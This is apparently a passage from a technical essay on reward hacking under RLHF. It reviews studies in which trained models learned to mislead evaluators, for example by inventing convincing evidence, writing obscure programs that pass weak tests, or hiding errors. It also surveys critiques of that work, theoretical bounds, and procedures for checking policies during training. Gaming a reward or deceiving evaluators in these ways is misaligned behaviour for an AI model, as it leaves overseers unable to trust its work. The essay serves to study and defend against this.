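A judge can also be too suspicious. In a second example, a successful installation normally leaves no message, and the judge suspects that the agent skipped it. The agent then learns to print long logs to prove that it did the work, even though the judge dislikes reading them. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification, and they call the hidden error in the first example deceptive inflation. They prove that if the best policy under RLHF is not truly optimal, and the truly optimal policy scores lower under RLHF, then the policy RLHF prefers must show at least one of these faults.

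Knowing exactly what the judge can't see helps, but not always. If some change G′ to the values leaves the judge's expectation the same after every observation, so that

$$\sum_{s'} B(s' \mid o)\, G'(s') = 0 \quad \text{for every } o,$$

then the judge makes the same choices with values G and G + G′. (Adding a constant to every value makes no difference either.) A successful installation, for instance, looks the same whether or not the agent had suppressed errors, so the judge's choices reveal only an average of the two values. In four small test cases, a learner that knew the judge's beliefs found the best policy in three, and the researchers put one of those successes down to luck.

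### Experiments with human evaluators

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested whether a policy trained on a learned or simplified reward becomes better at fooling people. They used questions about long stories from QuALITY and algorithmic programming problems from APPS. For the questions, they trained Llama-2-7B on a reward model fitted either to general preferences from Chatbot Arena or to human evaluations of answers to such questions. For the programs, they rewarded passing the two easiest tests, because people in a pilot study had mostly checked programs with a few simple tests of their own.

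The evaluators were 35 experienced readers, who had three minutes per answer, and 10 engineering and computer science students, who had ten minutes per program. For 250 questions per dataset, they judged answers the model gave before and after training, without knowing which were which. The false positive rate below is the share of wrong answers they accepted, counting only questions that both versions of the model got wrong.

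| Training reward | Change in approval, percentage points | Evaluators' error rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general preferences | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific evaluations | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three settings. The evaluators spent slightly longer on the programs written after training (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests, so they weren't trying less hard. The trained model's wrong programs were harder to read and could pass all the tests an evaluator wrote. When it answered questions about stories wrongly, it gave more consistent arguments and invented more convincing evidence. Models trained on correctness itself misled people far less often.

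*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, identifies a serious problem in the code for the story experiments. The reward models never saw the stories, and the policy saw only the openings, which in about 86–88% of cases didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The policy could rarely find the right answer, and the reward model couldn't recognize one, so arguing more convincingly was almost the only way for the policy to earn more reward.

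Chandna and colleagues reran the general-preference setting with full stories, a newer model (Llama 3.1) and step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. With the newer model but without the stories, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. They repeated only one of the three settings and had no human evaluators, so their result doesn't show whether the improved model would also have become more misleading when wrong.

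Wen and colleagues replied that limited information was part of the design, because real judges can't check long documents either. That is true of many judges, but the original paper presented the setup as ordinary RLHF and didn't mention the missing text. The human results are therefore good evidence of what happens when a reward can't detect quality, but they tell us little about how often normal training leads to that outcome. The programming result has fewer known flaws, although the code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited answers to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable programs.

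### Newer results

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) also reports that approval rose while honesty fell. After RLHF, more than 80% of a model's responses got the evaluator's top rating, which the paper describes as a 48% increase. On a benchmark about advising shoppers, all four kinds of misleading language measured became more common: empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering (misleading people with true statements).

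*RLHS* (2025) tries to improve the judge by collecting feedback only after a simulation of what followed from the model's advice, so a shopper who bought the wrong product can mark the advice down. In tests outside the training domain, models trained this way did better on every measure than both the original model and ordinary RLHF models. *ContextRL* (2026) gives more information to reward models for systems that handle images as well as text. The more reference information these reward models received, the larger the share they caught of 30,000 wrong responses that had previously passed as correct. Both results support putting resources into what the judge can see, which also follows from the derivation for impression labels.

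*Reward Bias Substitution* gives the clearest recent example of a correction failing during policy training. The researchers trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on a newer Skywork reward model and subtracted a penalty for length. Responses got shorter, as intended, but the policy also expressed more confidence and answered fewer open-ended factual questions correctly. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their original levels, so the penalty caused both changes. The experiment needs repeating on models with more than 3 billion parameters.

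The same paper proves that no score computed on a fixed set of responses can always distinguish a successful correction from one that moves the bias elsewhere, even if the true quality of every response in the set is known. Testing responses from the trained policy can distinguish them if the team also measures features it wasn't trying to correct. None of the 30 published corrections reviewed in the paper came with enough evidence of this kind.

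### What a correlation under the old policy guarantees

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines a proxy relative to a particular policy. A reward is an r-correlated proxy if it has a positive correlation r with the true reward on the situations and actions that a chosen base policy produces. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for the proxy gets less true reward than the base policy.

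Their traffic simulation shows why the base policy matters. With human-like driving, a higher average speed goes with shorter journeys. But a policy trained to raise average speed made cars block the motorway entrances. Traffic already on the motorway moved freely, and the cars behind the blockage never arrived.

Their theorem limits how much harm this can do. In the notation used here, with every gain measured in standard deviations under the base policy, it says

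$$\text{gain in } Q \;\ge\; \frac{1}{\rho}\left(\text{gain in } J - \sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

The χ² divergence measures how far the new policy has moved from the base policy. It is the average ratio of a response's new probability to its old one, taken over the new policy's responses, minus 1. Its square root is the most a policy at this distance could gain from the part of J unrelated to quality. The bound doesn't assume normal distributions or light tails, but it doesn't cover responses the base policy never produces.

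For best-of-n selection, χ² is n²/(2n − 1) − 1, so we can compare the guaranteed gain in quality with the actual gain in the normal example. At ρ = 0.8 and n = 5, the bound guarantees a gain of 0.45, and the actual gain is 0.93. The guarantee turns negative at n = 22. At n = 100, it guarantees only that quality falls by no more than 2.1, while quality actually rises by 2.0. With a better judge, at ρ = 0.95, the bound still guarantees a gain of 0.33 at n = 100.

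Training can soon move a policy too far from its starting point for the bound to be useful. A policy 10 nats away has a χ² of at least 22,000, so at ρ = 0.8 the bound would guarantee an improvement only if J had risen by more than 89 standard deviations. A negative bound means that ρ and the distance can't rule out a fall in quality, not that quality fell.

The definition of hacking also leaves out some behavior that worries developers. Under it, a policy that keeps its original accuracy but makes its mistakes harder to notice isn't hacking the reward, because it is no worse than the base policy. This would exclude most of what Wen and colleagues measured.

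Laidlaw and colleagues recommend penalizing χ² divergence instead of KL divergence. In their RLHF test, a larger reward model stood in for the true reward. The base policy scored 16.37, and training without a penalty lowered this to 9.16. The best KL penalty gave 16.81 and the best χ² penalty 16.94. The two penalties differ by less than the KL result's variation between random seeds (0.27), so the test is strong evidence for using a penalty but little evidence for choosing one over the other.

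### Checking during training

Developers therefore need new measurements as the policy changes. At regular checkpoints, they can generate responses to prompts kept out of training and have both the hurried judge and the careful one label a sample of pairs, as they did when first estimating ρ. Some pairs should contain two responses from the current policy, to give a new estimate of ρ, and others should match a current response with one from the starting policy, to show whether quality has improved.

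The second kind of pair is essential because ρ alone can mislead in both directions. The table shows the check for three of the examples above, assuming a careful judge who always recognizes the better response.

| What training has done | ρ among the new responses | Hurried judge prefers new to old | Careful judge prefers new to old |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 100, normal errors | 0.50 | 99% | 95% |
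| Best of 10,000, heavy-tailed errors | slightly negative | over 99% | 61% |
| Every response ignores errors | 0.80 | 98% | 2% |

In the first row, ρ has dropped sharply although training has gone well. In the last row, quality has collapsed but ρ hasn't changed, because the fault shifts every response by the same amount. The hurried judge strongly approves of the responses in all three rows. With 200 pairs, the careful judge's preference rate has a standard error of at most 3.5 percentage points, which is small enough to tell the rows apart easily.

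If both judges give scores, it also helps to track how much the careful judge's score rises for each extra point from the hurried judge. This slope stays at 0.8 in the first row, where selection has only narrowed the range of J, and falls to around zero in the second row.

Teams can run a version of the check before they train a policy. They sample 100 responses per prompt, keep the one the reward model scores highest, and have the careful judge compare it with a random one. This method, called best-of-n selection, won't find a habit that the starting policy almost never shows, so teams still need the later checks even if the reward model passes this one. At each checkpoint, the team should also rerun its tests for individual features.

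The team can use the fresh labels to retrain the reward model, but it then needs a separate sample for the next check. It should also test the careful judge with new planted errors modelled on the current policy's mistakes, since a judge who caught the starting policy's mistakes may miss these. If the reward keeps rising while the careful judge's preference for the new responses levels off or falls, the team should stop training and read the responses on which the reward model and the careful judge disagree most.
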